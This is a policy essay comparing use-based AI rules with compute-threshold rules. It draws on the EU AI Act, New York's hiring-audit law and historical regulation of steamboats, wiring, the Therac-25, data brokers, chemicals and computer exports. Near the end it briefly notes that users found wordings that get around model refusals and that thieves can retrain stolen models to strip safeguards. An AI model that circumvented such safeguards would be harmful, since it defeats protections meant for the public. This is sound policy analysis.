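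Their other main argument is for technology-neutral rules, which govern an activity and its consequences whatever technology people use. If an employer unfairly turns down women, the harm to them is the same whether a language model or a much older formula ranked the applicants. A neutral rule covers both, so a company can't escape it by switching methods, and legislators don't have to amend it whenever the methods change. A compute threshold, by contrast, may miss a bot that spreads misinformation but uses little compute, while covering a harmless climate model that uses a lot.

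This is a strong argument, though the AI Act is only partly neutral. It covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system, so a simple spreadsheet formula that ranked applicants just as unfairly could fall outside it. Ordinary discrimination law is closer to neutral.

Wang and colleagues also think task-specific systems are much easier to test. An evaluator can hold back some records with known outcomes and see how often the system predicts those outcomes correctly. In hiring, though, the known outcomes are often earlier managers' decisions, so a tool could do very well on such a test by repeating their prejudices.

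Even so, Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on technical properties as a last resort, if three conditions hold:

- a technology-neutral rule is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question;
- the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself;
- the benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it may do.

One of their examples is nuclear power, where waiting for harm would be absurd. They also mention bans on facial recognition, and a possible duty to build filters into image generators that block sexual images of real people made without their consent. AI that helps someone create a pandemic might qualify too. But they would also have regulators look at the other things an attacker needs, such as biological materials and a laboratory, where screening and licensing can still stop an attack. They accept that AI might weaken these barriers, for instance by finding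 ways to use materials that nobody controls.

The conditions are sensible but hard to apply to catastrophic risks. Wang and colleagues say it is nearly impossible to estimate the probability of such harms because there is little or no history to go on, and they cite this as a reason for acting in advance. But they also want the harm to be "plausible and evidence-based" and don't say how much evidence would be enough, so two people could accept all three conditions and still disagree about a law like SB 1047.

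In 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to add a rule much like the one on image generators. It bans systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. It covers "nudification" apps made for this purpose, as well as other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Legislators couldn't rely on intended purpose to cover these other systems, because providers don't sell general image generators as tools for abuse.

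### Chatbots have no single intended purpose

A company selling a ranking tool has a strong incentive to say what the tool is for, because customers wouldn't buy it otherwise, whereas a chatbot developer can sell its product without naming any particular use.

This causes trouble for American medical device law. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intention from outward evidence, including the company's claims, the product's design and how the company distributes it. In 2016 Congress excluded some software, such as wellness apps and certain tools that help doctors make decisions, but the exclusion for decision tools does not cover those meant for patients. The FDA relaxed its guidance on wellness and decision software in January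 2026, but the statutory test did not change.

Suppose a man with chest pain asks an app whether he is having a heart attack. If a start-up sells the app to answer such questions, the app is probably a medical device, and the start-up may need the FDA's permission to sell it. A general chatbot could give him the same answer while its developer maintains that it only offers information. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

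The FDA can look beyond a disclaimer like this and consider the product's design. But the test still gives companies a reason to be vague. It also puts the start-up at a disadvantage for being frank about what its app does, even though a wrong answer would be just as dangerous to the man with chest pain in either case.

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission tries to deal with vague statements of purpose. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost any use and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed recruiters using the system to sort CVs.

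This would stop the crudest evasion, but both remaining options have drawbacks. If a provider excludes no uses, it would have to meet the high-risk requirements for hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and many other uses at once. If it clearly excludes hiring, it would avoid the hiring requirements, but an employer that used the chatbot to rank applicants anyway might legally become the provider, because the Act can transfer a provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one. The employer would then have to account for the training data of a model it didn't build and can't inspect.

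Even a willing developer would struggle to meet requirements that legislators designed for simpler tools. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill, HB 60, that called for disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's outputs. A lender can list the factors in a credit score, but nobody can do the same for a paragraph from a language model. Language models are also harder to test, because their performance on a task depends heavily on how other companies adapt and instruct them.

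### How a job advert becomes a high-risk use

Legislators also have to decide how much of an activity a use-based rule should cover. Hiring, for example, involves many small choices before anyone picks a candidate, and AI can affect most of them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use the Texas bill HB 1709 to show how use-based rules can go wrong. On their reading, it covered the final decision about a job or service and the minor decisions leading up to it. For example, a business advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed a risk management plan and an impact assessment just to post the advert, because the platform uses an algorithm to select who sees it. The business might also have needed both documents if it had used a language model to help write the job description.

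Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the advertiser as a small business, but by their own account the bill exempted companies that the federal government classes as small, so the example works better for a larger employer. They also concede that judges might have rejected such a reading as absurd. No court had to decide, because the bill didn't pass.

The European guidelines suggest the worry is still realistic. Annex III explicitly includes targeted job adverts. The European Commission would treat an advertising system as high-risk if it profiled people to decide who should see a vacancy, but not if it simply placed an engineering job on an engineering website. Software that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications would be exempt, but it would be high-risk if it worked out the necessary qualifications itself. A recruiter using a chatbot to write the description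 could therefore move from an exempt use to a high-risk one by also asking it which qualifications the job needs.

The scope of these rules spreads partly because harm can start early in hiring. People who never see a vacancy can't apply for it, and the Commission notes that a job description based on past recruitment can put disadvantaged groups at risk of discrimination. A law that covered only the final ranking of candidates would miss both problems.

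But use-based rules also spread the burden of compliance. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that HB 1709 would have made ordinary businesses answer technical questions that expert researchers might struggle with. They expect that some businesses would have avoided AI altogether and others would have left decisions about it to senior managers. They think this would slow the technology's spread, citing the researcher Jeffrey Ding's finding that general-purpose technologies benefit from decentralised experiments. These are predictions from the text of a bill, so nobody knows how large the effects would have been. Legislators in at least a dozen states proposed bills with the same basic framework, and Colorado had already passed one in 2024.

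### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is much narrower. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year. The employer must also publish the results and notify applicants.

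The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 2,000 men and 2,000 women apply for a job, and the tool shortlists 200 of the men and 140 of the women. The selection rates are 10 percent and 7 percent, so the women's "impact ratio" is 7 divided by 10, or 0.7. American discrimination cases often use 0.8 as a rough warning level, but the law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that scores below that level. The audits cover only race and sex, so they wouldn't detect whether a tool marked down older applicants.

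For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked what 391 employers had disclosed to job seekers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

These figures are very low, but they don't show that the other employers broke the law. Local Law 144 applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers named "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

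The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for checking compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its work. The auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The violations were unproven, and 32 companies is a small sample for a city of that size, but the gap still reflects badly on the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

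Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did little proactive enforcement. This matters because applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool the employer never told them about, which makes complaints a poor way to detect this kind of violation.

### Can better rules fix these problems?

Texas legislators could have addressed the trouble with HB 1709 by limiting the bill to tools that play a major part in the final decision, which would have left out adverts and job descriptions. But New York's experience shows that a narrower definition gives employers more room to say that their tools fall outside it.

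The EU's exemptions handle this better than Local Law 144. A New York employer that decides its tool isn't covered leaves no public record. A European provider that claims an exemption has to register it and give the authorities its reasons on request, so they at least know which providers to check. The EU simplified the registration in 2026 but kept it. Registration won't catch a provider that denies its product is for hiring at all.

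Poor enforcement is easier to fix. Timko and Schmidt report that the New York department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Inspectors could resolve many of the unclear cases by asking employers what software they use instead of only checking their websites. But use-based rules will always need many inspectors. New York City alone has many thousands of employers, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

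The remaining reply is that developers should give the companies that build on their models the information they need. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must already explain the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build them into other systems, and suppliers of components for a high-risk system must give that system's provider the information and technical help it needs. With this information, the company selling the ranking tool could comply without guessing what is inside the model.

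But a developer can't say how fairly its model will rank applicants after another company has retrained it and written its instructions. The company selling the tool has to test that. If the tool discriminates, a court may struggle to decide who was responsible. As Wang and colleagues explain, American product law usually holds the maker of a component liable only if the component was defective or the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into the product. This rule assumes that people can tell the component from the rest of the product, which is much harder with a model that someone else has modified.

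A duty to pass on information is a reasonable way to support use-based rules, and it burdens developers far less than having to assess every possible use. But the duty applies to a model because the model can do many different things, whether or not anyone ever uses it for hiring, so it isn't itself a use-based rule.

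## How earlier general-purpose technologies were regulated

Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples of general-purpose technologies, which people come to use across most of the economy. Legislators, and sometimes insurers acting before them, made rules for steam power and electricity in particular settings, such as passenger boats or the wiring in buildings. Congress never passed a single law covering all uses of either technology. Chemicals are a partial exception to this pattern, because American law covers new substances across most of their uses. Another exception is the export limits that the United States placed on fast computers in the 1990s, which are the closest precedent for a compute threshold in AI.

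For each case it helps to ask what triggered the rule, how long after the harm it came, what it left out and whether anyone could correct its mistakes.

### Steamboats and boilers

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion came in 1816, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts, but Congress passed no safety law until 1838. According to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), Congress took so long because boat owners objected, it doubted its power to interfere with private property, and nobody could agree on why boilers exploded.

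*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then blew up. After an explosion on the steamboat Helen McGregor killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the theory, but few people on the rivers read their report. Even though the harm was obvious, people took decades to understand its cause.

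The 1838 law followed an explosion on the steamboat Moselle that killed 151 people near Cincinnati. It required boiler inspections every six months but didn't say what inspectors should check. The inspectors' only income from the work was the $5 that boat owners paid per visit, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners couldn't have paid.

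By one estimate, steamboat explosions had killed 3,270 people by 1848. Seven more explosions killed over 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Under the new law, a steamboat could not get the papers it needed to carry passengers until it complied. A boiler's working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch, and federal inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and could order changes at any time. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew couldn't tamper with it.

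Langlois and colleagues tested the effects of the 1838 and 1852 laws using estimates of how far people travelled on the western rivers. There were about 24 explosions for every billion miles travelled by passengers and crew in 1838. The rate had already fallen to about 8 by 1852, and dropped to about 2 in 1853. After allowing for the trend, the age of the boats and crowding, they found no effect from the 1838 law. Their estimates for the 1852 law imply about 65 percent fewer explosions per mile and 83 percent fewer deaths.

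This is good evidence that the second law worked, although around 1850 owners were also fitting glass water gauges and a new pump that kept boilers supplied with water while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened. Langlois and colleagues projected the explosion rate without the law, and it is more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice the actual rate in 1860. If the projection is right, the law partly brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

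The law's new inspection system covered only passenger boats. Freight boats stayed under the old system, and the law didn't apply to factory boilers. Even on passenger boats, inspection could fail badly. More than a thousand people died when the Sultana's boilers exploded in 1865. On land, Massachusetts wrote detailed boiler rules only in 1907, prompted by a 1905 explosion that killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code several years later, and states gradually adopted it.

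Mistakes in the steamboat laws were fairly easy to correct. Boats kept exploding after the 1838 law passed, so its failure was obvious. The average western steamboat was only three or four years old, so new boats with better boilers soon replaced the old ones. Owners of power stations or car factories have rarely been able to replace their equipment so quickly.

### Electric wiring

Insurers led the regulation of electricity because they had to pay for the fires it caused. When Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, local insurers were already issuing rules for wiring. In 1893 William Merrill, an electrical engineer, went to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair. The following year he opened a testing laboratory for insurers, which became Underwriters Laboratories.

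By 1895 Americans were using five different electrical codes, which was a nuisance for manufacturers. Insurers, engineers and architects met in 1896 to combine them, and published the National Electrical Code in 1897. The code had no legal force of its own, but an insurer could refuse to cover a building that did not meet it, and cities and states later wrote it into law.

The 1897 electrical code applied to the installation of wiring or equipment in a building. It was only loosely a use-based rule, since it made little difference whether the building was a theatre or a bakery. The code worked because an overloaded wire can start a fire whatever the electricity is for, so sensible rules about wire thickness didn't depend on foreseeing radios or refrigerators. Where a harm has the same physical cause in every use, a technical rule can work very well without a list of uses.

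The code left gaps. It covered only buildings, so it could not have protected John Feeks, a lineman who had died on overhead wires in Manhattan in 1889. Power companies' lines did not get a national safety code until the 1910s. Neither code covered smoke from coal-fired power stations, which eventually killed far more people than faulty wiring. Nobody could trace a particular death from that smoke to a particular use of electricity.

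The electrical code has been easy to correct for new buildings, and the National Fire Protection Association now revises it every three years. But older houses often keep their original wiring until somebody renovates them.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company. Hospitals installed eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government documents.

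American medical device rules applied to the Therac-25 because it was for treating patients. But AECL could present it as equivalent to machines already on the market, so it only had to notify the FDA before selling it. About 94 percent of devices reached the market this way in 1984. The claim of equivalence was misleading because older models had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent overdoses, while the Therac-25 relied much more on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors.

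At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The software could miss corrections made during the roughly eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets. It missed this one, leaving one part of the machine set for electrons and another for X-rays. The patient should have received 180 rads but may have received between 16,500 and 25,000. The screen showed an underdose, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later, and at least two other patients also died from their overdoses.

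Most hospitals had no way of knowing that others had had similar accidents. In February 1986 AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that its machine could not have caused a patient's injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. By then a patient in Georgia was suing the company, and AECL had altered the machines after an overdose in Ontario. The FDA acted on the software that spring, after Texas health officials reported the accidents in Tyler. It declared the machine defective in May, but hospitals kept using it with temporary precautions. After another overdose in Yakima, the FDA recommended ending routine treatment with the machine in February 1987, twenty months after the first overdose.

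The FDA insisted on hardware that would stop an overdose when the software went wrong, rather than trying to prove that the software was safe. In an internal memo that Leveson and Turner quote, one of the agency's directors wrote that his staff couldn't possibly find every way the software might fail. Requiring hardware protection was sensible, because the older Therac-20 contained the same software error but had protective circuits that shut the machine down. Technicians at the University of Chicago had been replacing its blown fuses for years without knowing the cause.

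Leveson and Turner write that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". Their point is one of the best historical arguments for use-based rules, because an inspector who had tested only the code could not have known which machine would kill somebody. It also supports asking suppliers for information about their components, because AECL had reused older routines without its quality manager knowing.

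The wider reforms took longer than correcting the machines, which was comparatively easy because there were only eleven and their owners were known. According to the FDA, a 1984 rule had required manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries, and Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. In 1996 the agency issued new rules on how companies design and test devices. Mintz's *Coverage of FDA’s AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021) explains that the agency cited a study of recalls between 1983 and 1991 in which design errors caused over 90 percent of software-related failures.

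### Personal data in the United States

Congress dealt with privacy one industry at a time. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people rights over the files that companies compile for decisions about credit, insurance and jobs. A 1988 law covered video rentals, after a newspaper published a list of films that a Supreme Court nominee had rented. A 1996 law led to privacy rules for doctors and health insurers, most of whom had to comply from 2003, and a 1999 law covered banks.

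Some of these laws apply because of what a company does with the data, and others because of what kind of company holds it. Under either kind of law, the same fact can be protected in some cases and not in others. If a woman tells her doctor that she takes antidepressants, health privacy rules protect the information, but they usually don't if she types it into a wellness app. A company can also guess it from her shopping without a medical record.

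Data brokers, which collect and sell information about people they have no dealings with, grew up in these gaps. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on nine of them, one of which had 3,000 categories of information on nearly every American consumer. Most people had never heard of these companies, so they could hardly complain or correct their files.

A broker could also try to avoid the credit reporting law by saying that its data was not for hiring or lending. Spokeo, which sold profiles of people, changed its terms of service in 2010 to forbid such uses. The FTC found that it had marketed the profiles to recruiters and had not done enough to stop existing customers from using them for the forbidden purposes, and Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle the case in 2012. A chatbot whose developer disclaims medical use raises much the same problem, except that the FTC had evidence that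 Spokeo itself had advertised to employers.

Correction has been slow and partial. Vermont has required data brokers to register since 2019, and California passed a law in 2023 that lets residents ask all registered brokers to delete their data through a single request, though this doesn't remove copies already sold. General privacy bills failed in Congress in 2022 and 2024. By then advertisers, lenders and police forces were buying brokers' data, which is the kind of entrenchment Collingridge described.

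The damage from the gaps is harder to estimate. Deaths from a boiler explosion can be counted, but someone who loses a job because of an inaccurate profile may never find out that the profile existed. This makes it easy for legislators to ignore the harm and for campaigners to exaggerate it.

### Industrial chemicals

By the early 1970s the United States had separate laws for pesticides, drugs and food additives, but a chemical used in paint or electrical equipment could fall outside all of them. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to close this gap. The act required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, whatever its industrial use.

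The law left about 62,000 existing substances on the market without a safety review. The EPA could order companies to test one only after showing that the substance might be dangerous or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. The agency therefore often needed evidence of harm before it could order the tests that would provide it. Within thirty years, the agency had required tests on fewer than 200 of the existing chemicals and restricted only five.

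Asbestos was one of the five. Its dangers were well known, and the EPA spent ten years preparing a rule that banned most asbestos products in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban. The Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of dealing with a risk, and the judges held that the agency had not properly compared the ban with milder measures. They also criticized its figures, which they took to mean spending $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives over thirteen years.

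The judges reasonably objected to the cost of some of the bans. But the ruling made the agency reluctant to try banning chemicals that were less well understood than asbestos, and Congress didn't change the law for another 25 years. The 2016 reform removed the "least burdensome" requirement and required the EPA to work through existing chemicals in order of priority and to decide whether each new chemical is safe before it goes on sale. In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still imported into the country.

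The trigger caught new chemicals quite well. The bigger problems were the exemption for existing substances and the amount of proof the agency needed before it could impose a duty. A use-based law could have had both problems, and the EU AI Act does exempt many high-risk systems already on the market. Supporters of use-based rules would therefore be too quick to cite this as a failure of regulating a technology instead of its uses.

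Chemicals are also hard to regulate under any rule because their harm builds up slowly. American companies began making PCBs, a family of oily chemicals used in electrical equipment, in 1929. Scientists found them accumulating in wildlife in the 1960s, and Congress banned their manufacture in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, but the PCBs already in rivers and soil remained there.

### Export limits on fast computers

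The United States also tried to regulate computers by their power before they had caused any known disaster. Officials feared that other countries would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons or break codes. From the early 1990s, companies needed a licence to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) traces the successive limits. The figures below from 1996 onward apply to a group of about fifty countries that included China, Russia and India.

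| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilians |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 for civilians |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for everyone |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about once a year. Ordinary computers were getting faster just as quickly. By 2004 a new desktop ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the speed that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992. Without the increases, the government would have had to license exports of ordinary desktop computers.

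Cheaper computers didn't make the military uses less dangerous. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, and mass-produced equipment soon reached that speed. The government raised the limit because it thought it could no longer control the slower machines, without showing that they had become harmless. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly criticised it for this. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 increase relied on a Stanford study that lacked enough evidence that the machines were uncontrollable.

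By 2000, people could also get around the limit by linking cheap computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" because these clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters gave a false sense of security, and Newsom later said SB 1047 could give one too. But clusters were harder to run than a single supercomputer, so the limit may still have slowed some buyers.

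The government could also loosen the limit too soon. It justified the 2002 increase by predicting that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available early that year, and named ten companies that would produce them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten, Unisys, was making such a server. Officials had relied on what the industry told them. The report added that the higher limit would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build themselves. The State Department replied that clusters had made control impossible, but a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster wasn't as capable as a single fast computer.

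Between 1996 and 2000 the system also took use into account, setting a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. This distinction was difficult to enforce once a computer had left the country. Russia obtained 16 IBM machines for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence requirements, and took two years to agree to move them. By January 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections to check how buyers were using their computers.

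The US government found it much easier to change the control threshold than to replace MTOPS, the unit in which it was expressed. Critics were calling MTOPS a poor measure by 1995, but Congress wrote it into law in the defence legislation for 1998. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls, but he kept them because the statute required it. The United States replaced MTOPS in April 2006, after the other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, had accepted a new formula.

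The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure gave too much credit to cheap processors. It counted low-precision calculations, which ordinary chips did for sound and video, and this could double a machine's apparent scientific power. The new formula counts only high-precision (64-bit) calculations and gives each type of processor a weight:

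Adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second).

Vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, have a weight of 0.9, and other processors have a weight of 0.3. Under the new limit of 0.75, exporters needed a licence for vector machines above about 0.83 trillion operations a second and for other machines above 2.5 trillion.

This was a better measure for the weapons work that worried officials in 2006, and it was still part of the export rules in 2023. But it didn't count the low-precision calculations that later proved ideal for AI. When the United States restricted exports of AI chips in 2022, it had to write a separate measure that included those calculations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how President Biden's 2023 order on AI also used compute as a proxy. The order let the Commerce Department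 replace its compute thresholds.

### What the cases support

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Trigger | Delay | What it missed | Correcting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Steam power on a vessel; stricter rules for passengers from 1852 | 22 years to a weak law, 36 to an effective one | Boilers on land; weaker rules for freight boats | Fairly easy, as owners often replaced boats |
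| Wiring | Installation in a building | About 15 years from the first power station | Power lines, old wiring, smoke | Easy in new buildings |
| Therac-25 | Sale as a medical device | 20 months to end routine use | Software errors, hospitals' reports | Easy, with eleven machines |
| Personal data | Purpose or type of company | Varied by industry | Data brokers, many apps | Hard once companies have sold copies |
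| Chemicals | A new substance | Often decades | Review of about 62,000 existing substances | Slow, and some pollution is permanent |
| Fast computers | Speed | Set before a known disaster | Clusters of cheap machines | Easy to change the number, slow to change the unit |

Use-based rules did best where the harm was visible, local and repeated. When a boiler exploded, people knew within hours which boat it was on, and enough boilers exploded for Congress to see that its first law wasn't working. Privacy laws did worse because the harm was spread thinly across millions of people and many companies contributed to it. Chemicals law also struggled with slow, cumulative harm, although it applied to substances rather than uses.

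Someone also has to look for the harm. Federal inspectors and fire insurers had the money and the motive to do so, but when Therac-25 patients arrived with burns, the manufacturer told hospitals that its machine couldn't have caused them. This is a problem for use-based rules about hiring, because unfair rejections happen repeatedly but each applicant sees only their own. Unless an auditor can compare thousands of applications, the harm from a biased ranking tool is harder to notice than a steamboat accident, and more like the harm from a data broker.

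The limits on computer exports offer some support to both sides of the AI debate. They show that a government can maintain a capability threshold for years by raising it, but also how easily it can lose track of what the threshold is for. However, an exporter has to ship a computer across a border, where officials have a chance to stop it, while an AI model can be sent abroad without a physical shipment.

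Six hand-picked cases can't prove much about which trigger for regulation is better. People are more likely to remember technologies that caused disasters and then got new laws than those that ordinary courts or insurers handled quietly. Whoever sorts the cases also knows how they ended, and could easily call the electrical code a success for either use-based or technical triggers, depending on the argument. Adding genetic engineering, where scientists restricted a technique before it had hurt anyone, would make the pattern less clear.

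The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a law's trigger. Chemicals law had a different trigger from steamboat law, but it also had slower harms, a heavier burden of proof and a court ruling against it. Even within one case, a law can easily get too much credit. Explosions per mile travelled on the western rivers fell by 91 percent between 1838 and 1860, but most of that fall came before the 1852 law. Langlois and colleagues could separate the earlier fall from the later one only because they had figures for every year.

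A better test would compare places that regulated the same technology differently at the same time. Massachusetts had detailed boiler rules from 1907, when most other states had none, so a historian with good accident figures could check whether factory safety improved faster there than elsewhere.

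## How capability triggers work and what they miss

The American export limits on computers depended on how fast a machine could calculate. The main trigger in today's frontier AI laws is a similar measure, training compute. In the EU, a developer whose model passes the threshold has to notify the European Commission, test the model and add whatever safeguards the tests show are needed.

### From a compute estimate to safeguards

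Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training starts, it has to estimate the training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation that works for many large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

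The 6 comes from how training works. To process one token, the model does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The company's model therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the threshold of 10^26 in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, by Maldonado for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, compares these state laws. The example is close to a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which the research group Epoch AI estimates used 3.8 × 10^25. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on the same tokens, would need only 2.7 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds.

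The company can also work from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. With either method, the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent. A company that reported 8 × 10^24 in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

Once a company knows its model will take more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It will usually know before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. In the notification, the company gives its estimate and explains how it arrived at that figure. Under the AI Act, the model is then presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and is classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.

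The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the safety duties that come with this classification. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft. These duties begin with the main training run and last as long as the model is in use. Compute therefore determines which models a provider must examine closely, and the safeguards each one needs depend on the evaluation results.

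The European Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models to run its own evaluations and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

### The case for acting before anyone uses a model

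The best-known argument for this kind of rule, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), predates all of these laws. The paper, written by 24 people from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argues that rules for high-risk settings are valuable but would leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed.

One reason was that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, had seemed to arrive suddenly. Researchers disagreed about how sudden these jumps were, but the argument doesn't depend much on the answer, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task. Users had kept finding abilities that developers had missed.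 Asking a model to reason step by step, for instance, made it much better at some problems.

Anderljung and colleagues also doubted that developers could make a released model safe. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users had repeatedly found wordings that got around the refusals. Developers often can't tell which requests are harmful, because a company writing to its staff and a propagandist may ask for the same kind of text.

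They also argued that models spread. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within a week people had posted copies online. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work found that the imitation fell well short of ChatGPT. Someone could also steal a model before its release.

The point about spread is the strongest of these because it explains why acting later would fail. Unpredictable abilities are harder to use as a basis for a compute threshold. If nobody can predict which models will be dangerous, a threshold based on their size can't identify them either. Anderljung and colleagues partly accepted this. They suggested 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train a model, as an initial way to find models worth examining, and warned that their definition was too imprecise for regulation.

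They also left out narrow models because they thought more targeted rules would suit them better, even though a drug-discovery system had already generated more than 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. EU law makes a similar distinction. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP, together with an ability to generate language or turn text into images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but makes an exception for models that can only do a narrow set of tasks.

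Wang and colleagues object that a compute threshold would catch a harmless climate model. These rules partly avoid this problem because they exclude a model that only forecasts the weather, however much compute it uses. But they also exclude a model that only designs proteins or predicts how viruses mutate, even if it would be far more useful to someone making a weapon.

### How Article 51 allows for mistakes

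The AI Act presumes that a model trained with enough compute has the abilities of the most advanced models. In its notification, the provider can argue that its model exceptionally lacks them, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The provider's duties still apply while the European Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties stop, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

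A provider can't get its model exempted from a capability trigger by pointing to its safeguards, because the European Commission regards these as a way of managing a risk that the model still poses. This seems right, because someone who steals a model can often remove its safeguards by retraining it.

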